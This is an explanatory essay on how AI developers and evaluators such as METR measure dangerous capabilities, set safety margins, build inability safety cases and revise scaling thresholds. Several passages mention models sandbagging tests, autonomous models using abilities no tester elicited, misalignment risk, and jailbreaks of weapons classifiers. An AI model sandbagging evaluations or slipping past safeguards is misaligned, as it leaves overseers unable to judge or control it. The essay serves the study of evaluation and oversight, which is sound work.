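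More runs reduce only the error that comes from luck in individual attempts. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page that collects its later estimates, describes a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, the agent passed about a third on every run and failed about a third on every run. Running those tasks again would add almost no information. To narrow the interval much further, the tester would need more tasks, which are far more expensive than more runs.

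The runs are also expensive if the tester follows the protocol, under which the computing budget for a task should be at least twice the cost of the human labour it requires. For a 128-hour task, at METR's minimum rate of $50 an hour for its programmers, that comes to at least $12,800 per attempt.

METR left the size of the allowances to the developer, because it depends on what the developer plans to do. A developer that plans to publish a model's parameters has to allow for the fine-tuning that anyone might do afterwards. A developer that plans to train a larger model has to allow for what that model will be able to do, because the model could be stolen as soon as the developer has it.

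The protocol makes only one numerical recommendation, which applies when a tester follows the protocol and measures a horizon below one hour. In that case, METR thought it unlikely that keeping, using or deploying the model, or scaling it up by as much as four times, would create more than a 0.1% risk of catastrophe. METR presented this as a very conservative judgement and did not derive it from data. The judgement's caution made it credible, but also meant that it soon stopped applying to the best models. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR put the horizon of OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, at 40 minutes and that of GPT-5, released in August 2025, at about three hours. The comparison is approximate because those estimates come from a fitted curve instead of the sum above, but frontier models had clearly passed one hour by August 2025.

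METR had expected developers to reach such limits. It suggested that they should often respond by pausing to build better tests, which would be less burdensome than protecting against risks that might not exist. It also warned that a developer under commercial pressure would have plenty of opportunity to design the new tests so that its model passed.

### How developers sized the allowances

To add an elicitation allowance to a training allowance, a developer has to express both in the same unit. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) proposed one in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They asked how much extra training compute would improve a model as much as a given enhancement does. If a model trained with an amount of compute C, using a new tool, performs as well as a model trained with C′ and no tool, then the tool's compute-equivalent gain is

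C′ / C.

A gain of 5 means that an enhancement improves performance as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would. Davidson and colleagues estimated such gains for tools, prompting methods, scaffolds, and ways of choosing between several answers or generating training data. Most gains were above 5, and some were above 20. Fine-tuning a model to use an enhancement typically cost less than 1% of what the original training cost.

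These estimates are rough because they come from published results, without new experiments. But expressing gains as multiples of compute makes the margin simple to calculate. If better elicitation might be equivalent to a 5-fold increase in compute, and the developer plans to increase compute 4-fold before the next test, the model needs a safety margin of about 20-fold.

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, Anthropic also measured its safety margin in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. It aimed to design tests that would trigger a warning while a model was still a factor of six short of the dangerous level. It promised to test its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools.

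A model that only just avoided the warning could then grow by a factor of four before the next compute-based test. That would leave a factor of 1.5 for everything else, much less than the gain from most of the enhancements in Davidson and colleagues' survey. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Anthropic, because the survey often measured gains over a model with no enhancements, while Anthropic's tests could already include the known ones. The buffer then had to cover only what people invented or improved between tests, but a factor of 1.5 is still a small margin for three months of such work.

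Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, had a similar design. The company aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. It said its early-warning tests would provide an adequate buffer, but did not say how large the buffer would be.

Both companies later moved from fixed multiples towards judgement. Anthropic's October 2024 policy called for a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation methods. Instead of applying the sixfold buffer, staff were to forecast informally whether further training and elicitation would improve the results before the next round of tests. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework introduced alert thresholds, scores that signal that a model may reach a critical level before the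 next test. The company said it might test more often or move these thresholds if the pace of progress made its buffer inadequate.

Anthropic has since made its own expectations part of a threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes how the policy that took effect in July 2026 sets a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. A model can trigger it if Anthropic observes or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. The acceleration must plausibly come from AI and not just from more computing power.

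A forecast can include factors that a fixed multiple leaves out, such as a new training method that staff already know is working, but it is much harder to check. The sixfold buffer was somewhat arbitrary, but an outsider with access to the test results and compute figures could have worked out whether Anthropic had kept to it. An outsider could check an informal forecast only if the company published it and later reported what happened.

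### What the EU's Code of Practice requires

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a regulatory document that covers elicitation and safety margins. Companies sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter applies to the most capable models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk.

The Code requires signatories to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation when they test these models. They have to minimise the risk that they miss capabilities or that a model deceives them, for example by sandbagging. The Code's examples of suitable methods include changing the amount of compute a model may use on a task, adding scaffolds and tools, fine-tuning, and improving prompts. The developer's elicitation has to at least match what the relevant misusers could manage. This is close to Redwood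 Research's rule that testers should be at least as capable as the adversary they stand in for. Elicitation also has to match how the model will be used, including the tools and scaffolds that products built on it will provide.

Signatories must also define tiers of risk in terms of capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. When they decide whether a risk is acceptable, they must include a safety margin. Under the Code, this margin must be appropriate to the risk and allow for limits, changes and uncertainty in the source of the risk, the assessment and the safeguards. A model's capabilities may improve after the assessment, the assessment may not have elicited its full capabilities, and people may get around the safeguards.

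The Code therefore includes every term in the sum at the start of this section and adds one for safeguards that fail. It gives no numbers or formula, so two companies could sign it and keep very different margins. Its most practical detail may be that developers should consider how accurate similar assessments were in the past. A regulator can ask a company for its earlier forecasts and compare them with later results, which is more concrete than asking whether a margin is appropriate.

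### Why past gains are a weak guide

When developers choose a safety margin, they have little evidence besides past improvements. If earlier scaffolds tripled results, developers may allow for another tripling. This assumes that the next method won't improve results more than earlier ones did, which past results don't guarantee.

The size of the margin also depends on which past results the developer uses to set it. METR's extensive work on GPT-4 in 2024 improved the model's results only a little, which suggests that a small margin is enough for a well-trained model. Two years later, the AI Security Institute raised one recent model's time horizon about sixfold just by letting it use more tokens. A developer that relied on METR's result would have badly underestimated that model.

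Training allowances look easier to estimate because METR has tracked progress over several years. When it enlarged its task suite in January 2026, METR (2026) found that the time horizon of the best models had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with 109 days on the older suite. For a developer that tests every six months, the newer figure implies an allowance of a factor of about 4.1 (2^(182/89)), and the older one about 3.2. Part of this growth comes from better elicitation of each new model, so a developer that adds a separate elicitation allowance may count some of it twice, which would make the safety margin too large rather than too small.

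Forecasts from such trends have still turned out too low. In January 2026, when the longest horizon METR had measured was about five hours, Ajeya Cotra predicted the year-end record. The long-run trend pointed to a little under 20 hours. She raised her median to 24 because progress might have sped up, and gave a 20% chance that the record would exceed 40. Within weeks, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, and by March Cotra considered her forecast much too conservative (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in November, METR's updated suite showed that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. If that means about 40 hours, a developer using Cotra's median as its allowance would have been short by a factor of about 1.7.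 This is only a rough check because the suite had changed in the meantime.

A steady trend can also steepen. If progress goes twice as fast, the time horizon doubles twice as many times between tests, so an allowance of 4 has to become 16. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval from 1.3 to 3. The time horizons of public models don't clearly show the same acceleration. Faisal gives their recent doubling time as 3.6 months, or about 110 days, which is no faster than METR's figures from January. The two estimates measure different things, and a cautious developer would plan for the faster one.

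Even a correct multiple may not provide the same amount of safety everywhere on the scale. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for the models. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A modest improvement could have erased a developer's tenfold margin in the first range. For tasks longer than 30 minutes, Fithian found a relationship close to METR's assumption, so a multiple is more informative there.

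The number of hours is uncertain too, because it depends on how long the tasks take people. METR usually averages the times of those who succeed and treats the result as exact. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for failed human attempts raises models' horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 12-hour estimate could be anywhere from about 5 to 28 hours. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

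A developer knows the growth rate better than the starting point. Error in the starting point does little harm if the threshold is relative, such as four times the horizon of a model that has already proved safe in use, because the same error affects both numbers. It matters much more if the threshold comes from outside the test, such as an estimate that a certain attack takes a skilled person 40 hours.

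### When models pass the hardest tasks

Every version of the margin calculation needs an upper limit on the measured score, and a test can supply one only if the model fails some of its tasks. Without failures on longer tasks, the tasks a model passes show that its time horizon is long but don't rule out a much longer one.

METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, but Cotra gives its 95% interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. Lee explains that the interval became so wide because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, which left little evidence to set an upper limit on the estimate. If a developer had set its danger threshold at 40 hours, the central estimate would have left a more than threefold margin, but the upper end of the interval would have exceeded the threshold. Under the rule in METR's 2024 protocol, the developer would have had to treat the model as dangerous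 even before adding a safety allowance.

So few tasks remained informative that small changes made a large difference. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved the estimate for Opus 4.6 from about 14 and a half hours to something like 8 or 20. The choice of statistical model also mattered more. METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its analysis in March 2026. The correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had a smaller effect on earlier ones.

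The problem was worse for Claude Mythos Preview. METR tested an early version that same month, and The Decoder reports an estimated horizon of at least 16 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. METR described that estimate as at the upper end of what it could measure without new tasks. Only five of its 228 tasks were at least 16 hours long. If a model passed three of five such tasks, the 95% interval for its success rate on them would run from 15% to 95%. If it passed all five, the results would set no upper limit on that rate.

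Mythos Preview has a higher central estimate than Opus 4.6, but the upper end of its interval is lower. This does not establish a tighter limit on Mythos Preview's capability, because when so few tasks are long enough, the upper end depends heavily on which tasks are in the suite and how the analyst fits the curve. In May, METR warned on its page of estimates that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had.

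METR could still use the lower end of the interval to say with some confidence that Mythos Preview had a horizon of more than 8.5 hours on these tasks, because that conclusion rests on tasks the model passed. A test that models have nearly mastered can show that capabilities are present long after it has stopped giving evidence that they are absent. The scoring rule in METR's 2024 protocol would have hidden this change. Any model that passed every task would get a total of 7 and a horizon of 273 hours, however capable it was. A reader who saw only that number might mistake the highest possible score for the limit of the model's ability.

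Longer tasks would restore an upper limit for a while. Most of the tasks behind METR's original estimates took people eight hours or less, and METR's *Progress Report* (2026) said that even the enlarged suite was nearly saturated. Lee calculates that, at METR's minimum rate of $50 an hour, having one programmer complete one 160-hour task costs at least $8,000. Fifty such tasks with two people on each would cost at least $800,000, and more if some people failed. Recruitment may be a bigger difficulty than money, because experienced programmers would have to leave their jobs for weeks to take part.

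The new tasks might soon become too easy as well. The longest tasks in the suite that Lee describes took about 30 hours. Adding tasks of up to 160 hours would cover about 2.4 more doublings of the time horizon. At 3.6 months per doubling, that is less than nine months of progress, and models keep improving while testers build the tasks.

METR extended its suite in November 2026, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported the results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review, says that the update includes tasks estimated to take people far longer than the old ones. Estimating how long tasks take costs much less than paying people to do them, but it makes the scale less certain at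 the task lengths now needed to set an upper limit.

The update also includes open-ended tasks that require judgement, and models still fail many of these. One task was to design a new test of AI capabilities, and METR's staff did not consider any of the designs useful. This leaves some room above current models, but less than before. Newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached a level that METR calls borderline above the bar, while models from a year earlier were clearly below it.

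Such a result is hard to turn into a safety margin. The calculation at the start of this section requires a distance to the threshold, but a verdict that a design is useless doesn't show how much better elicitation would have to be, or how much more training the model would need, to produce a useful one. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on tasks like these to remain difficult to establish. As with any other task, the failures may also come from the setup. Staff can also judge far fewer attempts than a program can.

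Testers also have little time to look for a better setup. METR (2026) had access to Claude Opus 5.5 for ten business days before the model's September release and tested it on five tasks. METR aimed to judge whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, and said its work was not meant to verify compliance with any particular threshold.

If a model has the capability that a threshold describes, no safety margin remains, and adding long, hard tasks to the test can't restore it, because an accurate test will place the model above the threshold. A wide interval around the score doesn't show whether the model has crossed the threshold, so developers whose model passes the hardest tasks can't tell from the score alone whether they need a better test or stronger safeguards.

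## Arguing that a model is incapable, and deciding when that cannot be shown

A developer that wants to release a model with light safeguards must argue from its test results that the model can't do serious harm. Engineers in nuclear power, aviation and railways write such arguments as safety cases, which set out the claims and evidence that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) adapted the method to AI in *Safety Cases*. They suggest that a developer can argue that a model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that safeguards would stop it, or that it would behave well even if it could cause one. For much more powerful systems, they expect developers to rely on the judgment of AI advisers that have proved trustworthy.

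An inability argument has to hold without any safeguards. The developer claims that the model couldn't cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even if it ran on unmonitored servers with plenty of computing power.

### From a list of harms to a failed test

Clymer and colleagues break the argument into six claims:

1. Experts have listed ways in which users, or the model itself, could cause the harm if nothing restricted the model.
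2. A model that can't do the chosen proxy tasks can't follow any of those routes.
3. The model fails the proxy tasks, even after fine-tuning on them.
4. Fine-tuning would have brought out the ability if the model had it.
5. The model will stay incapable for as long as it is in use.
6. The experts are about as good at finding routes to harm as real attackers and the model itself.

Only the model's failure on the proxy tasks is a test result. The other claims need judgement, although a developer can gather evidence for some of them.

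The choice of proxy tasks is a weak point. Clymer and colleagues suggest asking a model to set up an account on Mechanical Turk, a site that pays people for small jobs, to find out whether it could survive on the internet by earning its own money. But a model that got stuck on the registration page might still earn money elsewhere.

Planted skills can provide evidence that fine-tuning works, within the limits described earlier. The claim about the future is harder to support. Clymer and colleagues imagine a model that can't help anyone make a biological weapon until its developer trains it on hundreds of conversations with biology professors, and it works out the missing steps from them. Retesting after release helps only while the developer controls every copy.

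Clymer and colleagues think an inability argument can be very strong when a model falls far short of the abilities needed to cause a catastrophe, as with GPT-2, which is unlikely to cause one however cleverly people use it. But they rate the argument as weak for advanced systems, because a model that could automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some dangerous capabilities. Developers would then have to argue for safety in some other way.

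### A template for cyberattacks

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl et al., 2024) gives a more detailed inability argument for cyberattacks. It starts with the claim that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk and divides that into narrower claims until evidence can support each one directly. In its example, someone with technical knowledge but no hacking expertise wants to attack critical national infrastructure. The developer claims that the model can't raise this person to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice. To support this claim, the developer tests the model on capture-the-flag challenges, which involve finding and exploiting software flaws, and compares its scores with what an apprentice would achieve.

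The table shows how much of the argument depends on something other than those scores.

| Claim | Proposed support | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring will catch new kinds of attack in time | Threat monitoring, plans to revise the case or withdraw the model | Harm may come too fast, and withdrawing a model is costly |
| The developer has tested the easiest routes to harm | Earlier threat research, outside review | Governments keep some methods of attack secret |
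| The challenges and pass marks reflect real attacks | Trials with people of known skill, expert opinion | The developer may prefer challenges that its model fails |
| The model scores below the apprentice level | Test results, independent checks | Mistakes in running or interpreting the tests |
| The testers tried hard enough | Elicitation records, fine-tuning results, leaderboards | Attackers may have better data or unpublished methods |
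| The developer has considered every main way of missing a capability | None | Goemans and colleagues leave this as an assumption |

Testing the easiest routes saves a lot of work. Goemans and colleagues reason that a model that can't help with simple attacks is unlikely to help with difficult ones. But tasks that are hard for people aren't always hard for models. In Fithian's analysis of METR's results, tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly any harder for models than tasks that take 2 minutes. A developer therefore needs evidence that its ranking of attacks by difficulty also holds for the model.

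Goemans and colleagues consider two reasons a test can miss a capability, too little effort by the testers and sandbagging by the model. These may well cover every case, because "too little effort" is so broad, but someone then has to decide how much effort is enough. If the attackers are sophisticated, testers following the template keep improving prompts, scaffolds and fine-tuning until no spurious failures remain and further work brings diminishing returns. But returns can diminish with one setup while another would give a far higher score, as GPT-4 Turbo's results on the buffer overflow tasks showed.

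The template treats each claim as true or false, but Goemans and colleagues suggest that developers could assign probabilities. Suppose an argument needs six claims, each independently has a 95% chance of being true, and together they would guarantee safety. The chance that at least one is false is

1 − 0.95^6 ≈ 26%.

This is an upper limit on the risk rather than an estimate, because the model may be harmless even if the argument has a flaw. Clymer and colleagues give 0.1% as an example of an acceptable probability of catastrophe. To reach that through the argument alone, a developer would need the six chances of error to add up to about 0.1%, an average of less than 0.02% each. No developer has evidence that strong for a claim such as "our experts are as good as real attackers". A developer would also have to rely on other facts, such as how few people try to cause a catastrophe.

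### The dispute over upper bounds

Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute think tests can't set upper bounds on a model's capabilities. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, they argue that testers have no principled way to tell whether they have seen a model's best performance. They also point out that models learn from what they read during a task, so a model that can do only some parts of a dangerous task might learn to do the rest while attempting it.

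Barnett and Thiergart made an exception for misuse, provided that testers are better than attackers at finding dangerous uses. Testers can gain an advantage by using versions of the model without safety training or by fine-tuning it, but they lose that advantage if someone steals the parameters. Barnett and Thiergart thought testers in 2024 almost certainly fell short of this standard. They also doubted that testers could compare themselves with state attackers, whose abilities are secret.

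That exception doesn't apply to a model that acts on its own against its developer's wishes, because such a model can use abilities that no human tester has brought out. Fine-tuning may not help either, because people can't write demonstrations of a kind of attack that nobody has discovered.

Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, agrees that nobody can guarantee that a model's limits will hold against every future elicitation method. But he thinks testers can forecast a range for what the model could do. They would record how much money, labour and computing power they had spent, then predict what 10, 100 or 1,000 times as much would achieve, allowing for better methods. If the upper end of the 95% range crossed the danger threshold, the developer would treat the model as dangerous.

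Suppose testers spend $1 million and measure a time horizon of 4 hours. In earlier projects, each tenfold increase in spending multiplied the horizon by about 2, with a range from 1.5 to 3. If that continues, an attacker with $100 million would reach about 16 hours, with a range from 9 to 36. The central estimate is below a threshold of 24 hours, but under Hobbhahn's rule the developer would still have to treat the model as dangerous.

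Barnett and Thiergart's conclusion is too strong as a statement about evidence. If a test detects a capability 80% of the time when it is present, failing the test cuts the odds that a model has the capability to a fifth of what they were. Nobody seriously believes that GPT-2 is hiding the ability to run a cyberattack, but people are confident of this because GPT-2 fails far easier tasks. In the fields that matter most, the best models no longer fail tasks that are so much easier than the dangerous ones.

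Hobbhahn's approach depends on elicitation improving in a regular way, and the evidence for that is mixed. Nothing in METR's modest gains with GPT-4 in 2024 suggested the sixfold increase in time horizon that the AI Security Institute later got from one model with a larger token budget. But the institute also found that success on its cyber tasks rose by about the same amount each time the budget doubled, which is the kind of pattern forecasters need. The final probability may still be an expert's guess, as sceptics object, but testers could compare published guesses with later results and widen their ranges if they had been too confident.

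The two sides are closer on misuse than they first appear. Hobbhahn's forecast covers an attacker with a stated budget, and Barnett and Thiergart accept that testers could in principle assess what such an attacker can do. They still disagree strongly about autonomous models, because a forecast of what people will get a model to do doesn't show what it could do on its own.

### Who has to prove what

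Two developers can agree on every test result and still choose different safeguards. In the earlier example, a model that failed a test with 80% power still had an 8% chance of having the capability. A developer that considers models safe until shown otherwise would release it with light safeguards, while one that considers models dangerous until that chance is shown to be below 1% would add stronger ones.

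The choice of rule also affects how hard a developer wants to search for dangerous capabilities. Weak elicitation makes release easier if a model counts as safe until a test shows such a capability. A developer that has to rule the capability out has a reason to search harder, because weak elicitation undermines its case. It also has a reason to exaggerate how hard it searched, so outsiders need to see the elicitation records.

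The sensible burden of proof depends on what a mistake would cost. If safeguards cost c and would prevent expected harm H from a capable model, they are worth having when the probability p that the model is capable satisfies

p > c / H.

If the safeguards cost $20 million and would prevent $1 billion of expected harm from a capable model, they break even at a 2% probability that the model has the capability. At 8%, the developer should add them even though the model probably lacks the capability. Adding cheap safeguards requires much weaker evidence of capability than cancelling a release.

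Clymer and colleagues recommend that regulators also review a "risk case", in which someone argues that the model is dangerous. People would then look for evidence on both sides, as in a trial.

According to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company began in October 2024 to require staff to make an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each threshold, instead of running a set of tests chosen in advance. In its review of the policy's first year (on its policy updates page; Anthropic, 2026), the company admitted that some recent evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason in steps or taking the best of several answers. Anthropic thought it unlikely that this had hidden much capability.

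### Precautionary decisions at Anthropic and OpenAI

Claude Opus 4 was the first model for which Anthropic could not make the case that it was unable to significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. In May 2025 the company released it under stronger safeguards, called ASL-3, although it had not established that the model had reached that capability threshold. The safeguards included classifiers that block dangerous exchanges and better protection against theft of the model.

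OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025, when it treated ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and carry out tasks, as having High capability in biology. It said it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. In February 2026 it did the same in cybersecurity with the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex.

OpenAI took a different approach to the open-weight gpt-oss in August 2025, relying on its fine-tuning study to argue that the model fell short of High. This may be partly because OpenAI could put filters around ChatGPT agent, but nobody can enforce filters on a model that people run on their own computers. Treating gpt-oss as High would probably have meant not releasing it.

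An article on gentic.news argues that thresholds bias decisions towards "not crossed", because that is the default verdict when the evidence is unclear. It recommends intermediate warning levels that weaker evidence could trigger. Anthropic has sometimes added safeguards while keeping the verdict at "not crossed". For example, it concluded that Claude Mythos 5 had reached the threshold for known chemical and biological weapons but not the one for novel weapons, and introduced protections against both.

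Once a developer adds safeguards, it has to argue that users can't get around them. Clymer and colleagues point out that this argument has the same structure as an inability argument. Experts list ways to defeat the safeguards, try them and fail, and the developer claims that attackers would fail too. A red team that finds no jailbreak (a way to make a model give answers its safeguards should block) hasn't shown that none exists.

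Anthropic has tried to measure how well its own testers do at this. In February 2026 it set a goal of finding jailbreaks for its weapons classifiers at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders who earn rewards for reporting them through its bug bounty programme. Anthropic reports in *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) that it met the goal on 6 October with an automated system, whose findings it compared with those from bounties that ran from April to September.

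This is a rare attempt to test the claim that testers match attackers, but bounty hunters are not the strongest comparison. In his commentary on Anthropic's August report, *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz notes that the AI Security Institute had been much better at finding jailbreaks than Anthropic's other sources.

Safeguards also have to be switched on. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the filters were off for these chats from May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with these safeguards, until April 2026. About 50,000 people took part. Webull reports that Anthropic found no evidence of misuse but acknowledged that there could be similar gaps elsewhere.

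### The survey behind the Opus 4.6 decision

Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had not crossed a threshold for AI research, defined as the ability to do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company. Opus 4.6 had reached the ceiling on most of Anthropic's automated tests of this ability, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes the survey, whose key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its scaffold and tools. The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 employees had put the chance at 40%, they would all have chosen that answer, and the survey would have looked like unanimous evidence of inability.

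Five employees initially chose a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had either had a different or easier threshold in mind or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Anthropic then said that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR found that one of the five had never directly answered the question, and expected Anthropic to correct the report. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, but it warned that asking only the people with worrying answers to explain their answers could make the model look less capable.

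The survey's wording may have had the same effect. The form told employees that the survey would be a main input to the decision, and the key question appeared in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". Because of its earlier research, METR also doubted that people can accurately judge how much AI affects their own work. It recommended a larger survey with neutral wording and an answer option for probabilities below 1%.

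METR nevertheless agreed that there was very little risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research. It relied on its own tests and on the fact that people had used the model for months without credible reports of it automating a dangerous field. METR would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in Anthropic's report. Its verdict came out in May, three months after the release, so some of the evidence that persuaded METR did not exist when Anthropic decided to release the model.

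Anthropic had acknowledged part of the problem in February, when it said it was getting harder to rule out that a model had crossed the threshold, and that doing so required judgements "more subjective than we would like". It also published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, similar to the one its policy would have required if the model had crossed the threshold.

### Thresholds that change

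Two weeks later, on 24 February, Anthropic rewrote the policy. Earlier versions had committed the company to keeping the risk from its own models acceptable whatever other companies did. Anthropic now argued that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the least careful would determine the pace of development. The new policy separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which the company says it can't promise to follow alone.

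The policy also recommends that developers make "a strong argument" for safety at each threshold, instead of following a fixed list of safeguards for future models, which Anthropic had found too rigid. Anthropic concedes that developers may disagree about what makes a good argument, and would like outside bodies to judge these arguments eventually.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) described the danger from novel weapons as moderately resourced groups making weapons far more destructive than COVID-19. Anthropic reworded the threshold in May 2026. Under the new wording, which it used for Mythos 5.1, a model crosses the threshold if a well-resourced team could use it in place of specialists who number perhaps a few hundred worldwide.

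Anthropic said the change would make the threshold match the threat more closely. The change lowered the level of harm to events comparable to COVID-19, but limited the threshold to one way of causing such harm. Mowshowitz considers this a reasonable main scenario but worries about ignoring others. The new wording also makes it easier to argue that a model is incapable, because a model that can't replace a specialist falls below the threshold even though it might still help a team in some other way.

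On 8 July Anthropic revised its AI research threshold too. One way to cross it is for AI to double the pace of AI progress. In the policy's example, computing power and better algorithms together produce a ninefold scale-up in a normal year, and doubling the pace would make it 81-fold. The revision clarified that the threshold doesn't apply if AI only offsets a slowdown from other causes and overall progress stays level. Anthropic wants the threshold to mark the point at which progress becomes self-reinforcing, and says this point has been difficult to define.

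The company's next Risk Report came out on 14 August and covered the period to 15 July. Anthropic concluded that it hadn't reached the AI research threshold but, as SiliconANGLE reports, said it was "less confident in this assessment" than before. Part of its evidence came from CoBench, a test in which models try to diagnose problems that Anthropic's staff have already solved. The best internal model scored 62.8%, up from 50.3% for Mythos 5. Anthropic thought a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85%, which two more improvements of the same size would reach.

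The evidence about the pace of progress was even closer to the threshold. Anthropic said publicly that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. METR, which saw the unredacted report, calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's figures. It thought Anthropic might already have crossed the threshold by mid-July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned against that view.

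In the same report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". METR reviewed this judgement in October, and its best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and considered the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment. If METR is right, the safety case will weaken as models improve, unless better evidence about safeguards or alignment replaces the argument from limited capabilities.

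Mowshowitz complains more broadly that companies change their thresholds when a model is about to cross them. He accepts that rules sometimes need loosening, but thinks developers should honour a threshold even when they believe crossing it would be harmless in a particular case, because a commitment has little value otherwise. He credits Anthropic and OpenAI with making mostly sensible release decisions so far, and expects them to act on an obvious danger even if a model is technically below the threshold.

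### Meeting a threshold on expectation

On 10 November 2026, in an amended filing for its planned sale of shares, Anthropic said it had met its AI research threshold, but it did not identify any model that had crossed it. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that the company based the decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. One day earlier, Anthropic had said that Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest model, did not appear to meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible because the filing concerned the direction of the company's research rather than any single model.

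The policy allows this because Anthropic can cross the threshold by either observing or expecting a doubled pace. Benchmarks show faster progress only after the research behind it has finished, so a company that waits for them may act too late. In the first version of the filing, in October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. A week later it added that this had already happened.

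Anthropic therefore didn't wait for a test to show the capability, though the rule "safe unless shown capable" would have allowed it to. But outsiders can't properly check the decision. METR could examine acceleration that had already appeared in Anthropic's data, but the company redacted forecasts for future models from METR's published assessment. Anthropic said it did this to remove information that could speed up other developers. The filing doesn't identify the models or give the expected amount and timing of the acceleration.

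Under the policy, Anthropic plans to respond to this threshold with ambitious security research, records of all critical AI development, and systematic checks of its models' behaviour. It must also get an outside review of any heavily redacted Risk Report that covers a "highly capable" model, which it defines as one that has crossed the AI research threshold. Anthropic declared the threshold met because of models it expects to build, so it isn't clear whether the review requirement already applies. The company said it was still working out the implications.
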